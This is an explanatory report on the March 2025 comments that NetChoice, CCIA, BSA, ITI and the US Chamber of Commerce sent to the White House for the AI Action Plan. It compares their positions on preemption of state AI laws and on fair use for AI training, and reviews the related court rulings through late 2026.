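# Trade groups' March 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan

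## What did the White House ask, and which trade groups answered?

The Trump administration published the AI Action Plan, its statement of policy on artificial intelligence, on 23 July 2025. Before writing it, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain, and it had received about 10,000 replies by mid-March 2025. Many came from trade groups, which companies fund to represent them to government. Six trade groups that lobby in Washington on AI are NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the US Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress. Together they represent most of the large American AI developers. A search found no response from Chamber of Progress, and the other five did not all ask for the same things.

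### The request

President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025, in Executive Order 14179. Three days earlier he had revoked President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Trump gave senior advisers 180 days to develop the plan, according to *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*, a bulletin from the law firm Mintz. That put the deadline at 22 July. The president's science adviser, the White House "AI and Crypto Czar" and the national security advisor led the work.

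On 6 February 2025 the government published a request for information (RFI), a non-binding call for comment, in the Federal Register (90 Fed. Reg. 9088). The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) says only that officials will take comments "into consideration". The notice carries the foundation's name because NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing and networking, ran the exercise from an office there for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

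The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for the "highest priority policy actions" for the plan rather than answers to set questions. It encouraged people to propose concrete actions and listed about twenty topics they might address, from chips, data centres and energy to procurement and export controls. The list included "risks, regulation and governance" and intellectual property, but not state AI laws or fair use, the copyright rule that AI developers rely on when they train models on other people's work, so groups that wrote about either of those chose to raise it themselves.

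OSTP said it wanted a plan that would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and it said Biden's order had hampered them in this way. In their comments, NetChoice and the US Chamber both quoted Trump's stated aim of promoting "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security." A phrase or goal that appears in both a filing and the final plan may therefore have started in the White House, which makes the groups' influence on the plan harder to judge.

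Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages. The response had to include a statement letting the government reuse its contents "without attribution", so officials could use a proposal without naming its source.

### Two counts of the responses

Comments closed just before midnight on Saturday 15 March. Mintz soon afterwards gave the total as 8,755. On 18 March the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that had itself submitted a comment, found a count of more than 8,700 on the Federal Register's website, but none of the comments were public yet. For some weeks, people outside government could read only the comments that submitters had chosen to post.

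In April the White House (2025) announced that OSTP had published over 10,000 comments. The official archive at NITRD puts the number at 10,068, after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. That total is higher than the March figure even after the removals, so the two figures probably cover different sets of comments. Most likely, the March figure covered only comments made through the web docket, while people could also write by email or post. No official explanation of the difference has turned up. For the size of the response, 10,068 is the better number.

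Most of the comments came from individuals. In *AI in every home*, an IAPP analysis published after the plan's release, Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan counted about 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, professional associations, academics and state or local governments. The six groups account for a small part of that total. Other trade associations also filed, including the American Bankers Association, the Consumer Technology Association and TechNet.

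### The six groups

**NetChoice** calls itself a trade association of "leading internet businesses". Its members in 2025 included Amazon, Google and Meta, all of which develop AI models. In *Comment for the Record*, dated 14 March, NetChoice's policy director, Hedger (2025), told OSTP that several members would send their own comments and urged officials to adopt those suggestions as well.

**CCIA** has many of the same members, including Amazon, Google and Meta, as well as Apple. It filed on 15 March, the deadline. In CCIA's (2025) announcement two days later, its counsel Josh Landau credited members with many of the key innovations in AI and said that "without their contributions, modern AI technology would not exist."

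**BSA** represents companies that sell software to other businesses. Its comments are dated 12 March (BSA, 2025), the earliest of the filings whose dates are known. BSA's membership is also the best documented, because it named 39 member companies in a separate submission on copyright to OSTP and the patent office on 8 May (BSA, 2025). The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and the Canadian developer Cohere, but not Amazon, Anthropic, Google or Meta. BSA also noted in that submission that its members both own copyrights and license other people's, which gives them interests on both sides of copyright disputes.

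**ITI**, a global technology trade association whose members in 2025 included Google, IBM and Microsoft, answered the RFI. MeriTalk's news report *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light* quotes its response several times, including a warning about a "tidal wave" of state legislation. The reporter writes that the response went to the Office of Management and Budget, which is probably a mistake, since the RFI went out on OSTP's behalf. A search found no copy of ITI's letter, so its exact date is uncertain and the only evidence for what ITI wanted is the passages MeriTalk quoted.

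The **US Chamber of Commerce**, the broadest of the six groups, answered the RFI with a letter dated 14 March, *USCC AI Action Plan 31425* (2025). Its later filing on another subject, *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025), describes its members as companies of every size and sector, including small businesses and local chambers. The Chamber does not publish a full member list, so public records don't show exactly which AI developers it spoke for. Many of its members are probably AI customers, such as banks, hospitals and retailers, and a law regulating the use of AI would affect them as much as the companies that build it.

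**Chamber of Progress** has no connection with the US Chamber. It is an advocacy group that Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) describes as "backed by Big Tech companies", and its backers have included Amazon and Google. A search turned up no filing by the group in the March 2025 docket, though it may have filed one, since a single entry is easy to miss among ten thousand. The comment Bloomberg Law reported is from October 2025 and responds to a later OSTP request. It is good evidence of what the group wanted by that autumn, after the plan had come out, but it can't substitute for a March filing.

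Several member companies also wrote for themselves. OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, all members of BSA, each sent OSTP a comment. So did Google, and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* summarised its filing alongside those of Microsoft and IBM. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported that Amazon and Meta also weighed in. The limit of one response per institution did not prevent this. Google could put its views to OSTP through NetChoice, CCIA and ITI and again under its own name, so four filings that agree may represent far fewer than four independent opinions.

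### Fair use

US copyright law gives authors control over the copying of their work. Fair use is the main exception: it permits some copying without the owner's permission. The rule is in section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976, where Congress told courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (a novel gets more protection than a table of facts);
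3. how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

A judge weighs all four factors together on the facts of each case, so only some developers' training practices might qualify as fair use. Training a large model involves copying many whole works, often for profit, which counts against the developer. Developers answer that the model extracts statistical patterns from those works and doesn't republish them.

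In March 2025, it was still unsettled whether training AI on copyrighted works was fair use. Authors, artists and publishers had lawsuits pending in many courts, and the US Copyright Office was still working on a report about training. The White House could take a position and have government lawyers argue for it in court, but judges interpret section 107, the fair use provision, and only Congress can rewrite it.

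### State bills and preemption

Congress had passed no general law on AI by March 2025, but state legislatures were considering many AI bills. According to CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on state legislation, virtually every state saw at least one bill to regulate AI in its 2025 session. Businesses most often cited a figure from the consulting firm MultiState. The IAPP reported in March 2025 that MultiState's online tracker showed nearly 800 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. OpenAI's comment gave an exact number, 781.

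That number counts bills introduced, most of which fail in any session, and the IAPP noted that not all of them would have placed requirements on private companies. Businesses worried much more about a handful of measures than about the total.

The most important state AI law was Colorado's Senate Bill 205, passed in 2024 and due to take effect in 2026. It covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Both the developers of these systems and the businesses using them must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. California's privacy regulator was finishing rules on automated decision-making, and Texas legislators were considering a Responsible AI Governance Act. The think tank TechFreedom's *Public Comment on Privacy Working Group Request for Information* (2025)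 cites an argument that the Texas measure could burden Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI had announced in January.

The groups call this a "patchwork", meaning that differing state laws apply to the same product or company. An organisation representing state legislators took a different view. It told OSTP that the states had built up "expertise where little existed in government" and had produced bipartisan frameworks that the federal government could study as models.

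Most critics of the patchwork wanted preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution and valid federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them over conflicting state laws.

Preemption is express when a federal statute contains a clause that forbids states to regulate a given subject. NetChoice had drafted a model privacy bill with such a clause, and Hedger recommended the bill to OSTP. Even without a clause, a court can find conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both the state and federal rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts have also held that federal regulation of a field can be so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules.

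Each of these routes starts from a federal law. There was no general federal AI statute, so Colorado's act had little to conflict with, and a White House plan could not take the place of a statute. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan describe the plan as an advisory document "without force of law". A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation, but only under power that Congress has given it. The president can direct how agencies use such powers and can recommend a bill. Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* records that the White House was still asking Congress to preempt state AI laws in March 2026. A trade group that asked OSTP for preemption in March 2025 was in effect asking the administration to take its case to Congress.

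## What did the groups ask for on state laws and AI rules?

Of the five groups known to have answered the RFI, CCIA made the clearest request for preemption of state laws, specifically those on the most advanced AI models. ITI warned about state legislation and wanted the administration to work with Congress on AI regulation. BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce asked for consistent rules, which may or may not require preemption. NetChoice wanted Congress to override state privacy laws but did not ask for the same on AI laws.

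### CCIA and ITI

CCIA wanted federal legislation to "preempt state laws concerning the development and deployment of frontier AI models", according to extracts from its comments in Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. CCIA wanted full preemption in this area, but states could still address "specific gaps or unique local concerns" that federal rules missed. The summary it published with its comments listed "a unified national approach to AI policy" among its priorities but did not explain what would happen to state laws.

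CCIA limited its preemption request to frontier models, so the request would clearly cover a state law that required developers to test a frontier model before release. A good part of Colorado's law on high-risk AI might survive, because it applies to a simple program that screens job applicants as much as to a frontier model. But CCIA also thought the "vast majority" of AI policy would be best set nationally, so it may have wanted Congress to go further. Google, a CCIA member, used similar terms in its own submission, calling to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development," according to TechTarget.

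CCIA wanted federal agencies to clarify how existing law applies to AI. It saw a need for new legislation only where AI creates a risk that a human or ordinary software doing the same job would not. Under this standard, for example, discrimination in lending would not need an AI law, since a lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a loan officer or an algorithm decides.

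There is less evidence on what ITI asked for. MeriTalk quotes ITI's warning that "a tidal wave of state legislative activity could undermine the Administration's stated goals". The word "pre-empt" in the article is the reporter's, and it could mean either legal preemption or acting before the states do. Either way, ITI wanted federal regulation of some kind.

TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives outside the six groups, headed its request "Set Federal Guardrails to Preempt State Regulation". It also wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until the country had national standards. In return for preemption, companies would share with the government what they learned about national security threats. TechNet would still have let states regulate high-risk consumer uses of AI where no existing rule applied.

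### BSA and the US Chamber

*BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes BSA's request for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard for AI governance". BSA objected to different rules "from each regulatory agency and all 50 states", which it said would confuse both developers and the companies that adopt AI. BSA's members lose sales if their business customers are unsure what the law allows.

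A single standard can come from preemption, from states passing the same model law, or from federal agencies agreeing on common definitions. The five recommendations in BSA's summary of its comments do not include preemption. BSA later published guidance on preemption, as MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* reports, but that is weak evidence of what it asked OSTP for in March 2025.

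In its letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce described an approach based on a 2023 report by its own AI commission: take an inventory of existing laws, find the gaps, and fill them according to risk. A system that helps diagnose cancer would face stricter rules than one that sorts email. The Chamber warned that broad rules could discourage useful applications, and it wrote at length about the businesses that use AI. By its count, the share of small businesses using generative AI almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 40%.

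The Chamber's position on state laws is less clear. Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* reports that it raised "the need for consistency" amid fragmented policy. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says the Chamber asked for existing regulations to be clarified and legal frameworks harmonised. That paper uses the word "preempt" when discussing Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, but not the Chamber. Neither account makes clear whether the Chamber was complaining about conflicts between states, between federal agencies, or both.

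ITI praised the administration's commitment to a largely deregulated approach to AI, according to MeriTalk. Much of what the other groups wrote about rules has the same tone, but several groups, ITI included, also wanted the government to do more:

- BSA asked for more federal investment in research and development, a technical initiative to advance AI science, and support for open-source AI. It also wanted to expand the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data.
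- The US Chamber wanted support for public as well as private research, and more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. It also reminded officials that in 2023 it had asked senators to create a new office in the Commerce Department to coordinate AI policy outside national security.
- ITI wanted support for AI education and retraining, along with incentives for companies to develop AI talent.

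These requests are consistent with a preference for light rules, since a company may benefit from both fewer duties for itself and a larger government research budget.

### NetChoice

NetChoice presented three recommendations as steps the administration could take immediately and three as goals to pursue with Congress. Hedger set them out in this order:

1. Rescind and replace Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed in January 2025 to speed up the building of AI data centres. NetChoice liked the promise of faster permits and access to federal land, but not the conditions on wages, clean energy and climate reporting.
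2. Settle the antitrust cases that the Trump administration had inherited against large technology companies.
3. Undo Biden-era changes to the filings that companies must make before a merger.
4. Support a national law on data privacy and security.
5. Restore full expensing, which lets a business deduct the whole cost of an investment in the year it spends the money, and the tax credit for research.
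6. "Embrace and enforce existing law."

The antitrust request would have directly helped some of NetChoice's members. Hedger named Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as companies in litigation or under investigation, and at least three of them were NetChoice members. In the Google search case, Biden's Justice Department had asked for a ban on owning stakes in rival AI products. NetChoice said this would have forced Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, in which it had invested $3 billion. Trump's Justice Department had already dropped that demand, but it still wanted to restrict how Google favours its own products. NetChoice asked the department to seek a settlement with Google and to re-examine the other cases.

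The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before large mergers and other large deals. NetChoice argued that slower merger reviews reduce investment in AI start-ups, because investors back them partly for the chance that a bigger company will buy them. It estimated that the changes to the merger filing form more than quadrupled the paperwork and added $350 million in filing costs. To support its objections, it cited a comment it wrote in September 2023, when the new form was still a proposal, so the estimate may not apply to the final version.

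On AI rules, NetChoice relied on two principles. "Permissionless innovation" means that people may try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. "Regulatory humility" means that regulators shouldn't try to predict every misuse, and should respond to problems that do appear with "targeted, incremental, and sectoral" rules. Together, these principles put the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule, whereas a licensing system would make the developer show that a product is safe. This approach works well for harms that appear early and can be reversed, but less well for harms that are severe the first time they happen.

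NetChoice thought the burden would be hard to meet because so much law already applies to AI. Health privacy law and Food and Drug Administration rules cover its use in medicine, and fair-lending and credit-reporting laws cover its use in finance. Civil rights statutes prohibit discrimination in hiring and housing whatever tool the employer or landlord uses, and people can sue for defamation if deepfakes damage their reputations. NetChoice also listed state consumer protection and civil rights laws, so it was counting on some state law to deal with AI. It accepted that certain applications might need "targeted regulatory updates".

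NetChoice quoted a 2024 House task force to support letting each sector's regulator handle AI in its own field. This conflicts somewhat with BSA's approach, because a software company that sells one product to banks, hospitals and schools would answer to several regulators, a possibility BSA had complained about. Common definitions across agencies could reduce the problem but not remove it.

NetChoice asked for federal preemption of state law only on privacy. Its model bill would let people see and delete their personal data and opt out of its sale, and would require companies to tell them about serious breaches. It would apply to organisations handling data on more than 10,000 people, and state attorneys general could help enforce it. In exchange, it would supersede state privacy laws.

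Such a clause might also displace some AI rules, because states sometimes regulate automated decisions through privacy law, as California's privacy regulator was preparing to do. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2025) urged a House working group in April 2025 to support a federal privacy law that would preempt state AI frameworks, including requirements on automated decision-making. The effect of NetChoice's own bill on AI rules would depend on how courts read the clause. NetChoice did not raise AI preemption with OSTP in March 2025, but Hedger later praised a White House plan to override state AI laws, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

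### The requests compared

The table omits Chamber of Progress because no March filing by the group was found. "None known" means a group's published summary and the passages quoted in news reports contain no such request.

| Group | Preemption of state AI laws | Preemption by another route | Reliance on existing law | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | No request | National privacy law that overrides state privacy laws | Existing law covers most harms; targeted updates where needed | Settle antitrust cases; undo merger-filing changes; replace Order 14141; tax relief for investment |
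| CCIA | Yes, for frontier models; states may fill gaps | None known | Agencies clarify existing law; new law only for risks unique to AI | AI infrastructure; balanced export controls; privacy; open source |
| BSA | None known; wanted one standard in place of rules from agencies and 50 states | None known | Current copyright law for AI training | Research funding; National AI Research Resource; workforce training; digital trade |
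| ITI | Probably, but "pre-empt" is a reporter's word | None known | None known | Workforce training; faster procurement; better access to federal data |
| US Chamber | None known; wanted "consistency" | None known | Inventory of existing law, then risk-based filling of gaps | Research and workforce investment; export-control resources; cross-border data flows |

### How good was the evidence for a patchwork problem?

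Opponents of a patchwork of state laws argue that states adopt different definitions and duties, so a company that operates nationally has to track all of them. They say much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size, so it burdens small firms most, and that investment and innovation suffer as a result.

NetChoice made this argument in the most detail, but about privacy laws. Hedger wrote that California, Virginia and Colorado differ in how they define personal data, what consent they require and how they enforce their rules. He said companies often need specialised legal teams to keep up, but didn't estimate the cost. The only compliance cost NetChoice's comment gives in dollars is the $350 million for merger filings, which are a federal requirement.

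The known evidence on AI laws is weaker still. CCIA and ITI warned about what state legislation could do, and BSA about the "potential" for different rules. None of the published summaries or quoted passages from these groups contains a cost estimate. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* notes that commenters often cited the number of state AI bills instead. That number is a poor measure of cost because most bills fail, and because two states that pass identical laws create much less work than two whose laws conflict. TechNet made a more relevant point when it said that state bills used different definitions of AI and required different technical disclosures.

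The cost would have been difficult to measure in March 2025 because Colorado's law, the broadest, had not taken effect. OSTP had also asked for policy actions in no more than 15 pages. The groups were forecasting the cost, and privacy was a reasonable precedent because companies had been complying with different state privacy laws for several years.

How well the precedent applies depends on the kind of AI law. A website can show a different privacy notice to visitors from each state, but a developer can't realistically train a separate frontier model for each state. Conflicting rules about how to build models could therefore cause more trouble than conflicting privacy rules. But employment and lending laws already vary between states, and national companies comply with them. So the patchwork argument is strongest for frontier models, where CCIA asked for preemption, and weaker for laws like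 Colorado's, which cover the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending.

### The case for state laws

Defenders of state laws object that this argument is one-sided. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, from the New York State Senate, accuses two advocates of preemption of "exaggerating the costs of regulation and minimizing the costs of having none". As an example of what states have done, the consumer group Public Citizen cites laws protecting children from deepfakes, which it helped to pass, in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*. Many state officials also wanted to keep the power to act. Gorecki, Chun and Singer (2025), in *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, describe a letter in which attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium that Congress was considering that May, partly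 because of their role as "trusted intermediaries" for consumers.

Few of these defenders of state laws opposed a federal role. The attorneys general welcomed a federal partnership. The National Conference of State Legislatures told OSTP that "intergovernmental collaboration" was essential, Biometric Update reports, and asked officials to consult legislators from both parties.

Critics also dispute the claim that existing law is enough. A Just Security article on a later White House proposal warns that general laws "may not address AI's unique features, affordances, or risks". Negligence law, for instance, lets an injured person sue after an accident, but it doesn't normally require a developer to report a dangerous test result beforehand. CCIA's test would allow new legislation for a risk that only AI creates, and NetChoice accepted targeted updates, so critics disagree with those two groups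 partly about how many gaps existing law has, and partly about who should fill them while Congress does nothing.

After the AI Action Plan came out, Crenshaw answered the case for state laws on behalf of the US Chamber, arguing that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws", wherever they have their headquarters. Thierer made a similar point for the R Street Institute, a think tank, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He argued that states can't serve as the laboratories that supporters of state power describe, where one state tries a policy and others learn from it, when one or two large states in effect set the rules for everyone. He named California and New York.

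The complaint that one state's law can set the rules for the whole country is different from the complaint about confusion. If companies everywhere follow California's law, they have one demanding rule to obey, and the objection is that people in other states never voted for it. Both complaints can be true when states are strict in different ways, for example if California requires one kind of safety report and New York another. But a strict federal law would end the confusion just as well as a lenient one, so BSA's requests for a single standard and for a "flexible" one need separate arguments.

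The most important question is therefore what replaces the state laws. Hung (2026), discussing the 2025 moratorium, distinguishes a law that overrides conflicting state rules from one that bars all state rules and puts nothing in their place. CCIA's request is closer to the first kind, since it assumed that federal regulations would exist and let states fill the gaps. A historical study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that federal regulation is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. By that reasoning, the state bills the groups complained about also gave companies a reason to accept a federal AI law, and a moratorium with no replacement would remove that reason.

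## What did the groups want on copyright and AI training?

BSA and CCIA asked OSTP in March 2025 to support fair use as the legal basis for training AI on copyrighted works. NetChoice left copyright out of its six recommendations, and the US Chamber and ITI are not known to have asked for help on fair use in their responses. Chamber of Progress raised the subject with OSTP in October 2025, shortly after the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. By then President Trump had publicly sided with developers, but his AI Action Plan did not mention the issue. American courts had still not settled it in November 2026.

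### Who asked for what

At the mildest, a group could ask the administration to affirm that existing fair use law covers training. This would not change the law, but officials could repeat the position in speeches, trade talks and court briefs. BSA wanted the plan to use "US copyright law's flexibility to enable AI training". It also asked for copyright protection for AI outputs that involve enough human creativity, which matters to companies whose programmers write code with AI. CCIA listed "strongly supporting fair use in the U.S." as a way to secure access to data. Both groups were openly lobbying on the issue. Chatterjee and Miller (2025) reported in *BSA Illustrates How Companies Can Use Copyrighted Material Through Fair Use Exceptions* that BSA's top lobbyist, Craig Albright, said so a few days after comments closed.

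A statute that made AI training fair use would go much further, because it would bind judges. None of the six groups is known to have asked for one in March 2025, but Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit outside the six, told OSTP that legislation "explicitly recognizing AI training as fair use" would help prevent long court fights. Trade groups may have held back because asking Congress for a new rule can look like an admission that the current one doesn't protect AI training, and because Congress might write a narrower one.

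CCIA is the only group known to have asked for help with copyright law abroad. Fair use applies only in the United States, and many countries have no exception as flexible, so CCIA wanted the government to support text and data mining exceptions, which permit copying for computer analysis, "around the world". The European Union lets copyright owners opt out of commercial mining, while Japan's exception has no general opt-out. CCIA did not specify in its summary which kind it preferred. BSA's summary mentions digital trade policy but not these exceptions.

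The US Chamber's position is hard to determine. The letter on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce page opens with a passage from the first Trump administration that lists "respect for intellectual property" among American values. A newspaper and magazine association quoted the same passage to OSTP in support of paying publishers, so the quotation is weak evidence of the Chamber's view on AI training. The Chamber probably has both copyright owners and AI developers as members, which would be a good reason to stay out of the dispute.

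NetChoice was silent on copyright in its comments, but in 2024 it and Chamber of Progress had jointly led a brief supporting Anthropic in a copyright suit, according to *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025). Chamber of Progress' copyright policy director, Adam Eisgrau, said in the group's *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024) that making AI developers buy licences would harm creativity and competition and undermine "existing bedrock copyright law".

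### BSA's legal argument

BSA gave its fullest reasoning in its 8 May 2025 submission to OSTP and the patent office. It started from the rule that copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, ideas or mathematical concepts. To train a model, a developer breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words), and software calculates how the tokens relate across the whole collection. BSA argued that nobody owns the resulting statistical patterns. Its example was a predictive typing program, which could learn how English phrases usually end from texts as different as Flannery O'Connor's letters and anonymous website comments.

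This helps a developer most on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, because finding patterns in letters is a different purpose from reading them. It helps less on the second factor, the nature of the work, because O'Connor's letters are creative writing, which gets strong protection. Anyone is free to use the patterns, but that doesn't determine whether a developer may copy the letters to find them.

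So BSA also had to defend the copying. It distinguished the copies that make up a training collection from the temporary copies that a computer makes in its working memory while processing the collection. The public sees neither kind, and BSA called both "intermediate". It also doubted that the temporary ones count as copies, because the Copyright Act covers only copies that last more than a "transitory duration".

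The third factor is how much of the work was used, and AI developers usually copy all of it. Copying an entire work doesn't rule out fair use. Authors Alliance pointed out that fair use has allowed search engines to copy entire works without a licence. But BSA's point about temporary copies doesn't apply to the stored collection, which a developer might keep for years.

Finally, BSA argued that a trained model contains no copy of the works and doesn't compete with them. This argument concerns the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. It is convincing for predictive typing, because autocomplete doesn't substitute for a book of letters, and similarly for BSA's other examples, such as air traffic control, cancer diagnosis and climate modelling. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that can summarise the morning's news or write a romance novel on request, such as the one sold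 by OpenAI, a BSA member.

BSA said that a 2023 Supreme Court decision, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, did not change its analysis. The foundation had licensed to a magazine Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was made from a photographer's picture. BSA took the case to be about someone who had permission to use a work once and then used it again. That reading is narrow, because the Court also considered whether the new use had substantially the same purpose as the original. That test is easy for typing software to pass but harder for a product that answers questions about the news.

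BSA conceded that it was "impossible, and unnecessary" to conclude that every use of copyrighted works in AI is fair. It also accepted that AI outputs can infringe copyright and that owners should then have full remedies. It supported voluntary opt-outs, such as the robots.txt file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone. It wrote that a developer could "safely rely" on fair use to build a training collection from works to which the developer had "lawful access". That condition became important when a judge later ruled on Anthropic's pirated books.

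### What rights holders told OSTP

Publishers and entertainers answered that developers could pay for licences, and that many already did. The News/Media Alliance's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent on behalf of more than 2,200 publishers, counted over 100 publicly reported licensing deals with copyright owners including News Corp, the film company Lionsgate and Universal Music Group. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reported that more than 400 actors, directors, musicians and writers signed an open letter urging the government not to weaken copyright law. The signatories argued that AI companies could negotiate licences as other industries do.

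CCIA answered in *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026) that nobody could license the public internet work by work. The law professor Sag had made a similar point in his own comments to OSTP, *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025). Both sides are partly right. The deals show that a developer can pay a record company or newspaper group for its catalogue, but not that it could find and pay the owner of every blog post.

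The Alliance also used the deals as legal evidence. If publishers can sell training rights, a developer that trains without paying takes a sale from them, which counts against the developer under the fourth fair use factor. This reasoning is circular because an unpaid fee is a loss only if the publisher had a right to charge it, which is what the court has to decide. Judges have disagreed about how much weight the argument deserves.

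The Alliance and BSA agreed that existing copyright law was good enough, but they expected opposite results from it. The Alliance told OSTP that the law "does not require revision" and that questions about copyright and AI training were "best left to the courts". The Alliance pointed to a February 2025 ruling against an AI company, Ross Intelligence. BSA claimed strong support from case law, but its May submission did not discuss that ruling.

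The Alliance wanted the plan to encourage licensing and increase openness about training data so that publishers could tell when developers had used their work. It also asked the administration to oppose text and data mining exceptions with opt-outs, such as one the British government was considering. It said the technology for opting out didn't work and that small publishers couldn't monitor every crawler. Its position directly conflicted with CCIA's.

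According to Publishers Weekly, the Association of American Publishers asked the White House to reject a "bloated fair use defense" and to condemn the use of pirate sites for training, which it called "clearly illegal". It also wanted officials to work with Congress on transparency requirements.

### What the courts have decided

The February 2025 ruling came from a federal court in Delaware, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. Ross used headnotes to train a rival service. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that lawyers could ask Ross's system a question and get back relevant passages from court opinions. The judge decided that training on the headnotes was not fair use.

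On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld that result. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes it as the first American appeals court to rule on copyrighted material in AI training. The court held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright protection. It also rejected the fair use defence of Ross, which had designed its system to compete with Westlaw.

Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, since Ross's product retrieved existing text and did not write anything new. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning also threatens generative AI developers. Mills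 (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, describes a broader rule, under which training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The other accounts tie the result more closely to Ross's competition with Westlaw, which is the safer reading. Even on that reading, the decision shows that some trained models clearly compete with the works they learned from, so BSA's argument that they don't compete does not hold for every model.

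Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use. He held separately that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's copying of millions of books from pirate sites to build a central library. Anthropic still faced a trial over the piracy, in a class action on behalf of a large group of authors.

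A copyright owner can claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, without proving financial loss. With millions of books at issue, Anthropic could have owed more than a trillion dollars, according to Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025). The company settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025, and Mills reports that the court approved the deal in July 2026. Anthropic paid over pirated copies, and under Alsup's ruling a developer that bought its books would have had a good defence, so Mills goes too far in calling the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. The settlement set no precedent, and it ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training.

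In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the group of authors suing it had offered little evidence that its models hurt their sales. He accepted that Meta had copied their books for a new purpose, to train what he called "innovative tools" (quoted in Lee, 2025). But he thought a flood of machine-written books could damage the market for human-written ones, so authors with better evidence might win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) describes both California decisions as limited to their own facts. It also notes that the Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not.

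Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees for training as market harm, whereas the Delaware judge had considered a potential market for training data. Appeals courts will probably have to resolve that difference. Cases keep arriving, including one Canadian news publishers brought against Anthropic in October 2026. As of 5 November 2026, the courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

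### The White House and the Chamber of Progress letter

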